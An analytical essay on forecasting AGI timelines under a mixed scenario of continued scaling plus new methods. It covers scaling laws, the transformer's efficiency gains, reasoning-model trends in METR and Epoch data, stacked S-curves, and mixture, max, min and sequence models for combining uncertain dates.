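# Forecasting AGI timelines when scaling continues but new paradigms are also needed

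## What do "scaling", "paradigm shift" and "mixed scenario" mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at or above human level. Forecasters estimate when it will arrive using surveys, prediction platforms and quantitative models. Public debate tends to be between people who think developers will reach AGI by building bigger versions of current systems and people who think those systems cannot lead to AGI. Many forecasters take a middle position. They expect more computing power to keep improving AI, but they also expect that AGI will require new inventions, and they often put its arrival in the 2030s or 2040s. Describing this position precisely requires defining some terms, because forecasters use most of them loosely.

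### AGI and its timelines

Any AGI forecast depends heavily on how AGI is defined. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on the path from AGI to artificial superintelligence, uses the term for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) uses it for AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. A system could meet the DeepMind definition and still be of little use for tax law, because the median human is not a competent tax lawyer. Using the economic definition, Negele and colleagues judged in December 2025 that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier.

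Survey results give an idea of how much wording matters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor", a gap of 69 years. Even when the definition stays fixed, rewording the question can move the answer by ten to 15 years. The report itself defines high-level machine intelligence inconsistently. Its summary describes machines that outperform humans at every task, while its chapter on definitions sets the much lower bar of doing most human professions about as well as a typical human.

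Some disputes about AGI timelines disappear once each side specifies which event it is predicting. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it has measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right.

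In this literature, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AGI or some other milestone arrives. A single year only summarises that distribution, and different summaries of the same distribution can be years apart. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who published the scenario *AI 2027* with three colleagues in April 2025, note that it depicts something like their mode (the single most likely date) and that their median (the date by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived) is somewhat later. One would expect this order, because AGI cannot arrive in the past but could arrive very late, which gives the distribution a long right tail and makes the median later than the mode. A medium timeline is centred roughly on the mid-2030s to the 2040s, though authors draw the boundaries differently.

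### Compute, scaling laws and the current paradigm

Compute is the amount of computation used to train or run an AI system. Scaling means improving AI with more compute, more data or larger models while keeping the methods essentially the same. Forecasters like scaling because the improvements have followed regular curves. Genewein and colleagues write that performance has often followed approximate power laws in the number of a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), the amount of training data, and compute.

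A scaling law for compute alone has the form L = a·C^(−b), where C is the training compute, L is the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen), and a and b are constants fitted to experiments. Each doubling of compute multiplies the loss by the same factor, 2^(−b). If b is 0.05, for example, one doubling lowers the loss by about 3.4 percent and a thousandfold increase lowers it by about 29 percent. Steady gains therefore require exponentially growing inputs. Developers also need more data as compute grows. Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022, outperformed larger models trained on too little text, and Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality public human text between 2026 and 2032.

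Sarma and colleagues estimate that training compute for leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Progress also comes from algorithmic efficiency, the capability a method yields per unit of compute. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. Genewein and colleagues estimate that it grows about tenfold a year. If the two estimates are comparable, better algorithms contribute roughly a doubling each year. Scaling laws relate these inputs to prediction error, or loss. Nobody has a similar law relating loss to general intelligence, and a good part of the argument over AGI dates is about that relationship.

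Researchers call the methods that developers have been scaling the current paradigm. Its core is the transformer, a neural network that processes a passage by comparing every piece of text in it with the others, an operation called attention. Developers first pretrain a large transformer on an enormous body of human-made data, adjusting its parameters until it predicts the next piece of text well. They then tune it, partly with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to reward. Finally, they let the finished model use extra computation when it answers, for instance by working through a long chain of intermediate steps. People disagree about whether the reasoning models built on this last idea were a new method or a continuation of existing ones.

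Genewein and colleagues say that scaling up bare pretraining will not reach AGI. They add that standard practice moved beyond bare pretraining long ago and now includes elaborate tuning, reasoning at answer time, document retrieval, software tools, and "scaffolding", the surrounding programs that let a model act as an agent. This makes "the current paradigm" hard to use as a standard, because the term expands to cover new techniques as they are added. Two people who disagree about whether the current paradigm is enough may be thinking of versions from different years.

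### Three scenarios

In a pure-scaling scenario, the current paradigm reaches AGI with more compute and routine improvements. In a pure-shift scenario, scaling the current paradigm contributes little, and AGI requires different foundations. In a mixed scenario, AGI requires both continued scaling and at least one substantial new method.

Sarma and colleagues treat as a single "crux" the questions of whether scaling will keep delivering gains and whether the capabilities it delivers will ever be sufficient for general intelligence. Asking these questions separately helps to identify the mixed scenario, although Sarma and colleagues do not use them for that purpose. Somebody who answers yes to both holds the pure-scaling view. Answering yes to the first and no to the second gives the simplest mixed scenario. Answering no to the first points towards a pure paradigm shift, unless the gains stop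 for a specific reason, such as a shortage of text, and a new method removes the obstacle so that scaling works again. That case is also a mixed scenario.

A forecaster can believe in a mixed scenario and still have a short timeline. According to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in May 2026 that AGI could arrive in four years or even sooner, and he linked the prediction to growing confidence in the industry's technical direction. Researchers at his laboratory hold that AGI needs more than scaled-up pretraining. The two statements are compatible if the extra ingredients already exist or are close to being developed. To predict AGI in the 2040s, a forecaster who believes in a mixed scenario must also assume that the missing ingredient will be slow to arrive or slow to scale.

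The inference also fails in the other direction. A mixture forecast is a weighted average of the timelines for several possible worlds, so it can give a middle date even if no one expects AGI then. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that scaling works and AGI comes between 2028 and 2032, or that today's methods are a dead end and it comes between 2055 and 2065. If she spreads her probability evenly within each window, her average date is 2045, even though she thinks AGI has no chance of arriving in the 2040s.

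### Evolutions and true shifts

A "new method" can be anything from an extra training stage to a different theory of learning. Genewein and colleagues distinguish evolutions of the current paradigm, which keep its foundations and add to them, from "true" paradigm shifts. They count longer context (more text that a model can work with at once) and continual learning (learning that continues after the initial training) as evolutions. They think today's paradigm could develop fairly smoothly into AGI, mostly through added components such as further tuning stages and more scaffolding.

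A true paradigm shift departs sharply from the recipe of pretraining a large model and then tuning it. Genewein and colleagues list problems that might make such a shift necessary, though they do not claim to know that it will be. The most serious problems would undermine training on large, pre-collected datasets. Hallucination, in which a model confidently invents falsehoods, is one candidate because the training data do not label how uncertain each statement is. Another is learning to act from records of other people's actions, because those records can omit the causal information a learner needs to make its own decisions.

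Their most far-reaching candidate is the abstraction barrier, a hypothesis by Alexander Lerchner, one of the report's co-authors, that systems trained mainly on human concepts may be unable to form fundamentally new ones. They illustrate it by imagining a modern model trained on as much text as today, but with only pre-Newtonian science in it. They think it highly improbable that such a model would reason its way to general relativity. They suggest that overcoming the barrier directly may take a paradigm shift towards interactive learning, in which a system gets its concepts from its own interactions with the world. However, nobody has run the thought experiment at that scale, and they concede that the other problems on their list have all eased somewhat with newer models, through extensions of the existing paradigm.

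Genewein and colleagues don't draw a very firm line between the two categories. They discuss internal world models (learned representations of how an environment behaves that a system can use for planning) among the possible paradigm shifts, but elsewhere they mention agents built on general world models as an active area of research within the current paradigm.

The distinction between an evolution and a true shift matters for forecasting. Genewein and colleagues call it "near impossible" to predict true shifts and their effects. They point out that scaling is the only pathway they consider that has a historical record to which one can fit a model. Nobody knows what a new paradigm would look like or how much data, energy and compute it would use, so they regard forecasts that reach beyond a shift as close to vacuous. Their argument is strong when applied to the content of a discovery, but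 weaker against rough estimates of how often such discoveries occur, which don't require anyone to describe the next one in advance. In the mixed scenario, a forecaster can assess the progress of existing research programmes if the missing ingredient is an evolution, but may have nothing to assess yet if it is a true shift.

### RAND's archetypes

Sarma and colleagues classify people by their positions, rather than methods, and give a range of AGI dates for each position. They define AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level.

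| Position | View of current methods | Implied timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalist | Sufficient, with incremental improvements | Late 2020s to early 2030s |
| Paradigm-shift advocate, nearer end | Scaling continues, but AGI needs targeted architectural innovations | Mid-2030s to 2040s |
| Paradigm-shift advocate, sceptical end | Deep learning hits fundamental limits; AGI needs a new paradigm | 2050s or later |
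| Economic sceptic | Technical progress may be fast | Views on AGI vary; economic transformation in the 2040s or later |

The nearer end of the paradigm-shift camp is the closest published match to the mixed scenario. It combines continued scaling, the need for something more, and a medium timeline. But its row in the table also includes a gradual rise in capabilities after AGI and uncertainty about how fast the economy will absorb them, and a believer in the mixed scenario need not accept either. Sarma and colleagues also give an example of a "hybrid" view, in which a researcher expects continued gains from scaling together with significant architectural changes between scale-ups. This is almost exactly the mixed scenario, so it seems odd to treat it as a hybrid when the table has a row for it.

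The chapters that present the archetypes give no calculation deriving the years from the assumptions. The report synthesizes other people's forecasts, so its date ranges are best read as descriptions of what each camp tends to say. Sarma and colleagues also disclose that large language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) did the primary drafting, while the human researchers gave direction, checked facts and citations, and revised. The errors they caught in the drafts included invented references and conflated concepts. They take responsibility for the final text and are confident that any remaining errors do not affect its conclusions. Even so, it would be unwise to base a forecast on the exact boundary between "early 2030s" and "mid-2030s".

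The placement of individuals is also loose. Sarma and colleagues cite Yann LeCun, a Turing Award laureate and prominent critic of large language models, at both ends of the paradigm-shift camp. They give his proposed alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, as an example of the targeted innovation that people at the nearer end expect. This architecture learns abstract representations of the world by observation instead of predicting the next piece of text. In their next sentence, they cite him at the sceptical end for the view that current systems lack world models. In October 2024, LeCun estimated that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", with a long tail of later dates. That estimate would suit the nearer end, although his diagnosis makes him look like a sceptic.

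### Three cases on the boundary

Longer context can count as scaling, an evolution or a paradigm shift, depending on how a developer provides it, even if users see the same improvement. In a standard transformer, the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the text's length, so a window ten times longer needs about a hundred times as much computation for that step. Supplying the extra computation is scaling. Attaching a retrieval system that fetches relevant documents from an outside store is an evolution, because it adds a component and leaves the transformer unchanged. Replacing attention with a mechanism whose computation grows only in proportion to length is a paradigm shift, because it changes the architecture itself. Genewein and colleagues count longer context as an evolution, yet one passage of theirs calls the move beyond the fixed window a "critical shift".

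Learning from experience after deployment is harder to classify, because its usual name, "continual learning", covers two different kinds of change. A deployed language model's parameters normally stay fixed, and it loses whatever it picks up during a task once the text drops out of its context window. If a developer collects a month of interactions and runs another round of tuning on them, she has added a stage to an existing pipeline, and hardly anyone would call that a new paradigm. If the system instead revises its own parameters continuously and eventually gains most of its knowledge from its own experience, a fixed, pre-collected dataset is no longer its foundation. Genewein and colleagues count that sort of change as a major departure.

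Mamba and S4 are sequence architectures that do without standard attention and whose compute grows linearly with the length of the text. Suppose transformers stalled, and a laboratory then reached AGI by training a descendant of Mamba on the same chips, with the same data and the same next-word objective. This would be a paradigm shift, because a new architecture is a change of foundations. But the scenario would be mixed, because the laboratory would have needed all the compute that the industry had built up for transformers, and most of its data and engineering would have carried over. A mixed scenario differs from a pure-shift scenario in how much of the earlier scaling survives the change, and a new architecture can leave nearly all of it intact.

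Genewein and colleagues warn that researchers may recognise a new paradigm only once somebody has tried it at sufficient scale, which may be difficult with hardware and software designed for something else. An architecture that runs well on existing chips largely avoids this problem, and it may not count as a new paradigm at all. Sarma and colleagues allow scaling maximalists "incremental architectural improvements along the way", and Genewein and colleagues discuss sparse mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each input, as an architectural innovation that lets scaling continue for longer.

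### What the label does to the forecast

Suppose three forecasters, Ana, Boris and Chen, all expect compute to keep growing, some laboratory to work out how to make systems learn on the job, and AGI to follow in about 2037. They share this forecast but describe it differently. Ana regards learning on the job as engineering, one more training stage. If asked in a survey whether scaling will suffice, she says yes, and a reader of RAND's table groups her with the scaling maximalists, whose dates are several years earlier than hers. Boris considers learning on the job a substantial new method and calls his view mixed. Chen thinks a system that constantly rewrites its own parameters is a different kind of system, so he answers that AGI needs a new paradigm, which may place him among people who expect AGI after 2050.

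Counting the people in each camp therefore partly measures how they use the terms. Two questions help separate their views from their labels. Would AGI still arrive if compute kept growing but nobody worked out how AI could learn on the job? Would it arrive if learning on the job appeared tomorrow but scaling stopped? Ana, Boris and Chen answer no to both, so all three are describing a mixed scenario, even though Ana and Chen call it something else.

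The questions work less well if scaled-up systems invent the new methods themselves. Sarma and colleagues describe a strong form of scepticism on which current architectures can neither reach AGI nor invent the architectures that would, so human researchers must make the breakthrough first. Genewein and colleagues, by contrast, allow that AI systems well short of AGI may speed up the search for new methods. If such systems found the missing method largely by themselves, the scenario would still count as mixed, because AGI would have needed a substantial new method. But the date of AGI would depend mainly on how fast compute had grown, much as in a pure-scaling world.

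## What did earlier changes of method do to the pace of progress?

A forecaster who expects AGI to need a new method has to guess how much that method will speed up progress. Two earlier changes offer some evidence. In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, which replaced recurrent networks as the standard design for language models. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which it had trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The transformer was clearly a paradigm shift that changed the foundations of the field. Reasoning models kept those foundations, and their effect on the pace of progress can be interpreted in more than one way.

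### From recurrent networks to transformers

A recurrent network reads text one piece at a time. After each piece it updates its state, a fixed-size list of numbers that has to hold everything it retains from earlier text. The best-known type before 2017 was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which learns what to keep in the state and what to discard. Each update depends on the one before, so a chip cannot process the thousandth word of a passage until it has processed the first 999. In a transformer, attention lets each position draw directly on all earlier ones, and during training a chip can work on every position at once. This suits hardware that does thousands of calculations in parallel.

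Transformers also learn more from each calculation, and this advantage grows with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates which inventions made training language models more efficient. An earlier estimate had put the gain from better algorithms at 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

The researchers first varied the components of a small transformer one at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the switch from an LSTM to a transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the individual reductions gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Adding published estimates for untested changes, such as better training data, still left the total reduction below a factor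 of 100.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and fitted the scaling law L − E = A·C^(−α) to each family, where A is a constant and E is the loss that no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for a "retro" transformer with four components returned to their early forms, and 0.093 for a modern transformer. Switching from LSTMs to transformers therefore changed the exponent much more than years of refinements to the transformer did.

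If a transformer reaches a given loss with compute C, setting the two losses equal shows that an LSTM needs g(C) = k·C^(α_T/α_L − 1) times as much, where α_T and α_L are the two models' scaling exponents and k is a constant. With the fitted values, the exponent on C is about 0.39, so every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4. Gundlach and colleagues put that advantage at 7.9-fold at a loss their smallest models could reach, 29-fold at a lower loss, and about 77-fold at the training budgets of 2017.

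One estimate is that, at 2023 budgets, the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a 352-fold gain. The Chinchilla result adds a further factor of 3.7. It showed that developers should increase parameters and data in equal proportion, rather than put most extra compute into parameters as earlier advice recommended. Together, the two changes account for 88 percent of the estimated total gain of 3,360-fold, measured on a logarithmic scale so that each tenfold gain counts equally.

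The 2023 numbers are much less certain than the finding that the exponents differ. The largest runs used about 10^17 operations and the 2023 budget is about 10^22, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Making the gap between the exponents 25 percent smaller or larger changes the total to 485 or 35,860 respectively, even when the curves still match the experiments at small scales. Researchers have also put far more effort into tuning transformers than LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues concede that better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. In all their sensitivity checks, though, the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain.

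Genewein and colleagues hold nearly the opposite view, crediting efficiency gains to many small changes that add up rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers with the same mixture-of-experts design. The efficiency of the series grows by about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a constant two times that of ordinary transformers. A forecaster who reads that algorithms improve by some factor every year therefore needs to know the baseline, since part of that improvement may come from using an old invention at larger scale.

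The benefit of the transformer, introduced in 2017, depended on developers buying more compute, and would have remained modest if they had stopped. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 operations, all the algorithmic progress of the period might amount to only a factor of 20. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models the extreme case, in which better algorithms raise capabilities only as long as a developer has enough training compute to exploit them. A sudden leap in algorithms would then have little effect until the developer had more hardware. This is a strong form of the mixed scenario, because neither algorithms nor compute achieves much without the other. Because new algorithms may need large amounts of compute to show their benefit, an important invention can also look mediocre in a small test, which adds to the delay before anybody uses it fully.

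### How developers train a reasoning model

People had been prompting language models to write out intermediate steps for some time before 2024. Developers then began training models to do it well. OpenAI has not published its full training method, but the methods that have been openly described work roughly as follows.

A developer starts with a pretrained model and collects problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with known results or coding tasks with automatic tests. The model attempts each problem many times, each time writing a long chain of intermediate text and then an answer. The program marks each answer right or wrong. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the text in successful attempts more likely and the text in failed ones less likely.

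Suppose the model attempts a problem 16 times and gets it right four times. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25. A common version of the method subtracts this average from each reward, then makes right attempts more likely with a weight of +0.75 and wrong ones less likely with a weight of −0.25. If the model always or never solves a problem, the weights are all zero, so developers repeat the process over a large set of problems that the model solves only some of the time. No human has to write out the reasoning, because the model finds useful habits, such as checking its own work, by trial and error.

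Developers gained two new ways to use compute: training models with reinforcement learning and having the finished model write longer chains of thought when it answers.

### What happened to the trends

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many AI tests into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes it, found that the best score began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024, going from about 8 points a year to about 15. The first reasoning models came out five months later, so they cannot have caused the acceleration if that date is right. The date may be wrong because the method assumes a single breakpoint, and Epoch AI has acknowledged that real accelerations may be more gradual.

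A later analysis avoids the problem by fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI found that the frontier of reasoning models had advanced by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, close to the reasoning trend's value of 162.0. However, Epoch AI counts every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so the comparison is largely between later and earlier models.

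METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks an AI can complete with a 50 percent success rate. It calls this length the time horizon and measures it by how long the task takes a skilled human. In its original paper of March 2025, METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, it released a revised version, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks instead of 170 (METR, 2026). The revision did not change the long-run trend but made the recent one steeper.

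| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with original estimates for models before 2023) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A doubling time of 196 days means growth by a factor of about 3.6 a year, and one of 89 days means a factor of about 17. The periods overlap, so the table understates the contrast between the early years and the recent ones. The speed-up also appears in the original column, so the new tasks enlarged it but did not create it. On the revised tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

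The individual measurements are also rough. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. Only five of the 31 tasks that take a human eight hours or more had been timed with people, and METR estimated the times for the rest. There were few tasks left that the newest models could not do. The website Globaia reports that METR's longest measured horizon had reached roughly 17 hours by April 2026, and that METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable. One of the original paper's main authors wrote in a separate note for METR (2026) that many readers overstate the precision of the estimates, and that a time horizon is not the length of time an AI can work by itself.

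### A new method or another input?

One interpretation of these trends is that a better training method sped up progress. Scaling ordinary pretraining was adding about 6 index points a year, and the pace more than doubled after researchers found the new method. If the method caused the speedup, the next substantial invention might have a similar effect.

The other interpretation is that developers found another input to scale. Reinforcement learning had used little compute, so they could increase it very quickly for a while. If it took up 1 percent of a training budget, for example, raising it a hundredfold would only double total spending. After that, reinforcement learning could grow no faster than the total budget, and we would expect the pace of progress to fall back. On this view, the acceleration was catching up and is weak evidence about future inventions.

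Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that the move to reasoning models brought about the same gain as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. That is about one year of ordinary progress by Genewein and colleagues' figure for effective compute. But between September 2024 and June 2026 the index rose about 14 points more than it would have at its earlier pace, a difference equal to more than two years of progress at that pace. A single fixed gain looks too small to explain this. Either the method kept improving or developers kept putting more compute into it, and we can't tell which from the index.

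Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight types of curve by how well each predicted data it had not been fitted to. On three of four measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models showed both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as fast as that of non-reasoning models. A new method with a fixed benefit would be expected to produce a jump. The steeper trend could come from a new input or from a method whose benefit grows with scale, as the transformer's did. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, and according to the paper, heavier reinforcement learning, more compute for answering and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other.

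Their fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. They had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data, so they could have missed an acceleration. Even so, the three measures that did accelerate focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. If the speed-up is confined to such fields, it is weaker evidence about AGI, because most definitions of AGI include work that a program can't check.

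A controlled experiment could separate the two interpretations better than any trend line. A laboratory would train models with and without reasoning at the same total compute, allow both the same compute for answering, and repeat the comparison at several scales. Any gap at equal compute would show how much the method contributes, and a gap that widened with scale would make reasoning a change like the transformer, though smaller. Without such an experiment, forecasters could wait to see whether the pace drops once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of training budgets. A drop would make the case for a temporary catch-up much stronger, but AI systems may now be speeding up research themselves, which would complicate the evidence. Globaia reports that METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at one laboratory, Anthropic, had about doubled.

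I think the two explanations, a new training method and more compute, are compatible, because the new method made the additional compute worth buying.

### Stacked S-curves

Many technologies follow an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as they near a limit. The usual formula is the logistic curve. If a series of technologies each add their own curve, total capability is

P(t) = Σ K_i / (1 + e^(−r_i(t − t_i))),

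where K_i is the ceiling of technology i, r_i is its speed, and t_i is its midpoint, the moment when it reaches half its ceiling and its growth starts to slow.

Long before its midpoint, a logistic curve is almost exactly the exponential K·e^(r(t − t_0)), where t_0 is the midpoint. The ratio of the logistic curve to the exponential is 1/(1 + e^(r(t − t_0))). The logistic curve is 5 percent below the exponential when t is 3/r before the midpoint, and half the exponential's height at the midpoint. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 extends from about half to about twice the central estimate, so a forecaster could barely detect the difference from a single measurement of that quality, even at the midpoint. The forecaster must also estimate r from the same data, which makes the difference even harder to detect.

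Total capability can go on looking exponential indefinitely, even if every technology contributing to it flattens out. Suppose a new technology arrives every T years, and each rises at the same speed r to a ceiling g times as high as the last. At any moment, each technology is at the stage its predecessor had reached T years earlier, but with g times the capability. In an endless series of such technologies, total capability P therefore satisfies P(t + T) = g·P(t), so it grows by a factor of g every T years, with some ripple. The total is finite only if rT is greater than the natural logarithm of g.

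The exponential lasts only as long as new technologies keep arriving. With g = 10, T = 3 years and r = 2 per year, total capability at the current technology's midpoint is about 4 percent higher if that technology has a successor than if it is the last. The difference grows to 18 percent a year after the midpoint and to a factor of two after two years. A forecaster looking only at the totals would see the same trend in both cases until the current curve was well past its midpoint. To tell them apart sooner, she would have to know something about the successor itself.

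In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) applied the idea to METR's data on 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. A single S-curve fitted to these data had its midpoint in June 2025, which would mean growth had already begun to slow. They also built a model with two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning, and multiplied the curves instead of adding them because reasoning needs a good base model. In this version, the base curve passed its midpoint in November 2024 and the reasoning curve was due to pass its midpoint in June 2026. Progress would then level off without another breakthrough.

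The single S-curve had a lower mean squared error than METR's exponential, 27 against 340. The comparison is biased towards the S-curve because METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, while this error is measured on the horizon itself, where the last few models matter far more than all the others. Ge and colleagues say that the comparison is unfair and that they want to show a plateau is plausible, not to prove one. A conference version has the same stated aim but a bolder title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

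Their supporting theorem cannot describe an acceleration like the one after 2024, a limitation they do not discuss. The theorem concerns a product of evenly spaced logistic curves, f(x) = Π σ(x − iα), where σ is the logistic function and α is the spacing. The growth rate of this product is Σ (1 − σ(x − iα)), and every term in that sum falls over time, so growth can only slow down. The two-part model they fitted can describe an acceleration because its reasoning factor starts at one and rises sharply later.

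The single S-curve's forecast has since proved too low. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the midpoint, and METR's original estimates for the best models were 94 minutes in April 2025 and 138 in August. A midpoint in June 2025 therefore implies a ceiling of roughly three to five hours, well below the 17 or so hours reported for April 2026. The new tasks and the doubtful reliability of the longest measurements don't seem enough to explain that gap. The seven-month doubling that Ge and colleagues were disputing was also too slow, as it would have given about five hours by then. Their two-part model is harder to judge because its forecasts stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, when METR's tasks were already too easy to measure the best models well.

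Scott Alexander replied to the paper in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten. He accepts that every exponential eventually flattens, but objects to assuming that it will flatten just when someone is analysing it. His examples include forecasters who repeatedly predicted that solar power's growth was about to level off. He picked these cases because the predictions failed, so they can't show how often such predictions succeed. His discussion of airspeed records is more balanced. Propellers, turbojets and later engines each reached a limit and gave way to something better, until the record stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next technology.

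Alexander suggests assuming that a trend nobody understands will last about as long again as it already has. In the version he uses, a trend that is a years old has an a/(a + s) chance of lasting another s years. If the scaling era began in 2019, it is about seven years old, which gives a 22 percent chance that it ends within two years. The estimate depends heavily on the starting date. A forecaster who thinks the present trend began with reasoning models in September 2024 would put its age at about two years and the chance that it ends within the next two at 50 percent.

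## How can one forecast combine scaling with a discovery not yet made?

The age of a trend gives a rough idea of how long scaling might last, but it doesn't help predict when someone will make a discovery that scaling won't supply. A forecaster who expects AGI to need both has to combine at least two uncertain dates: when a developer will have enough compute and when someone will make the discovery. There are four basic ways to combine them, and each rests on a different assumption about the world.

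### Four structures

In the table, T is a date and F(t) is the probability that the date comes by time t. S and P denote the pure-scaling and pure-shift worlds, and w is the probability of the pure-scaling world. T_D is the date of the discovery, f_D is its probability density, and L is the scale-up lag.

| Structure | Date of AGI | Chance of AGI by time t | Claim about the world |
|---|---|---|---|
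| Mixture forecast | T_S with probability w, otherwise T_P | w·F_S(t) + (1 − w)·F_P(t) | One of two worlds is real, and nobody knows which |
| Alternative routes | min(T_1, T_2) | 1 − (1 − F_1(t))·(1 − F_2(t)) | Either route is enough |
| Joint requirements | max(T_1, T_2) | F_1(t)·F_2(t) | Both are necessary, in any order |
| Sequence | T_D + L | ∫ f_D(s)·F_L(t − s) ds | Scale-up cannot start before the discovery |

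The last three formulas assume that the two quantities are independent. The choice of structure can matter more than the inputs. For example, if one development probably comes close to 2030 and the other close to 2055, AGI arrives around 2030 when either is enough and around 2055 when both are needed.

A mixture is easy to confuse with alternative routes. A mixture assumes that only one account of AI is correct, whereas alternative routes let both research programmes run in the same world, with AGI arriving when the first one succeeds. Suppose scaling works with probability w, and research on new foundations will eventually succeed either way. The chance of AGI by time t is then higher with alternative routes than with the mixture by w·F_P(t)·(1 − F_S(t)), which is the probability that scaling would eventually work but only the research on new foundations has succeeded by time t.

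*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) forecasts when whole brain emulation, a running computer model of an individual human brain, will arrive. Emulation needs enough affordable computing power, a scanner that can record a brain in sufficient detail, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. Sandberg simulated 100,000 possible futures, drew a date for meeting each requirement, and took the latest of the three as the arrival date. Emulation arrived before 2064 in half of the futures where it arrived at all. He warns readers to be very skeptical of the predictions because they largely follow from his own guesses about the inputs.

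The median date for meeting all of several requirements can be later than the median date for any one of them. If two independent requirements each have an even chance of being met by 2035, there is only a 25 percent chance that both will be met by then. Complicated models have a similar problem. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that setting every input of its timelines model to its median sometimes gives a significantly different date from the median of many simulated runs.

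*Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that AGI probably needs several more ideas about intelligence, many of which depend on earlier ones. Its author has almost no idea how many are missing, and suggests starting from a mixture of Erlang distributions. An Erlang distribution describes the total wait for a fixed number of events that occur one after another, at random and at the same average rate.

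AGI is much less likely to arrive very early if it needs two discoveries in sequence rather than one, even if the average total wait is the same. If it needs one discovery that takes eight years on average, the chance of making it within a year is 12 percent. If it needs two that take four years each on average, the chance of making both within a year is below 3 percent.

### How averaging produces a medium date

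Suppose, for illustration, that AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time from 2028 to 2032 in the pure-scaling world, and at any time from 2045 to 2065 in the pure-shift world. If the two worlds are weighted equally, the mean date is 2042.5, which is impossible in both worlds, like the average of 2045 in the earlier example.

The median is no better. At equal weights, every date from 2032 to 2045 is a median, because half the probability lies on each side. With a weight of 55 percent on scaling, the median is 2028 + 4 × (0.50/0.55), or about 2031.6. With 45 percent, it is 2045 + 20 × (0.05/0.55), or about 2046.8. When a forecaster's confidence in scaling drops by these ten percentage points, her median moves by about 15 years, but her mean moves by only two and a half. Anyone who saw only the medians would overestimate how much she had changed her mind.

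The weights should also change as time passes without AGI. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, takes more weight away from models that assigned a higher probability to AGI arriving by now. In one of his examples, three models start in 1956 with equal weight and give AI research a one in ten, one in 100 or one in 1,000 chance of producing AGI in its first year. By 2020, the weight of the model that started with a one in ten chance has fallen to about 7 percent.

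A forecaster might start with equal weights on the two worlds. If she sees no AGI by the start of 2030, the same rule says she should lower her weight on the pure-scaling world to one third, which moves her median to 2050. Two more years without AGI would rule out that world and move her median to 2055.

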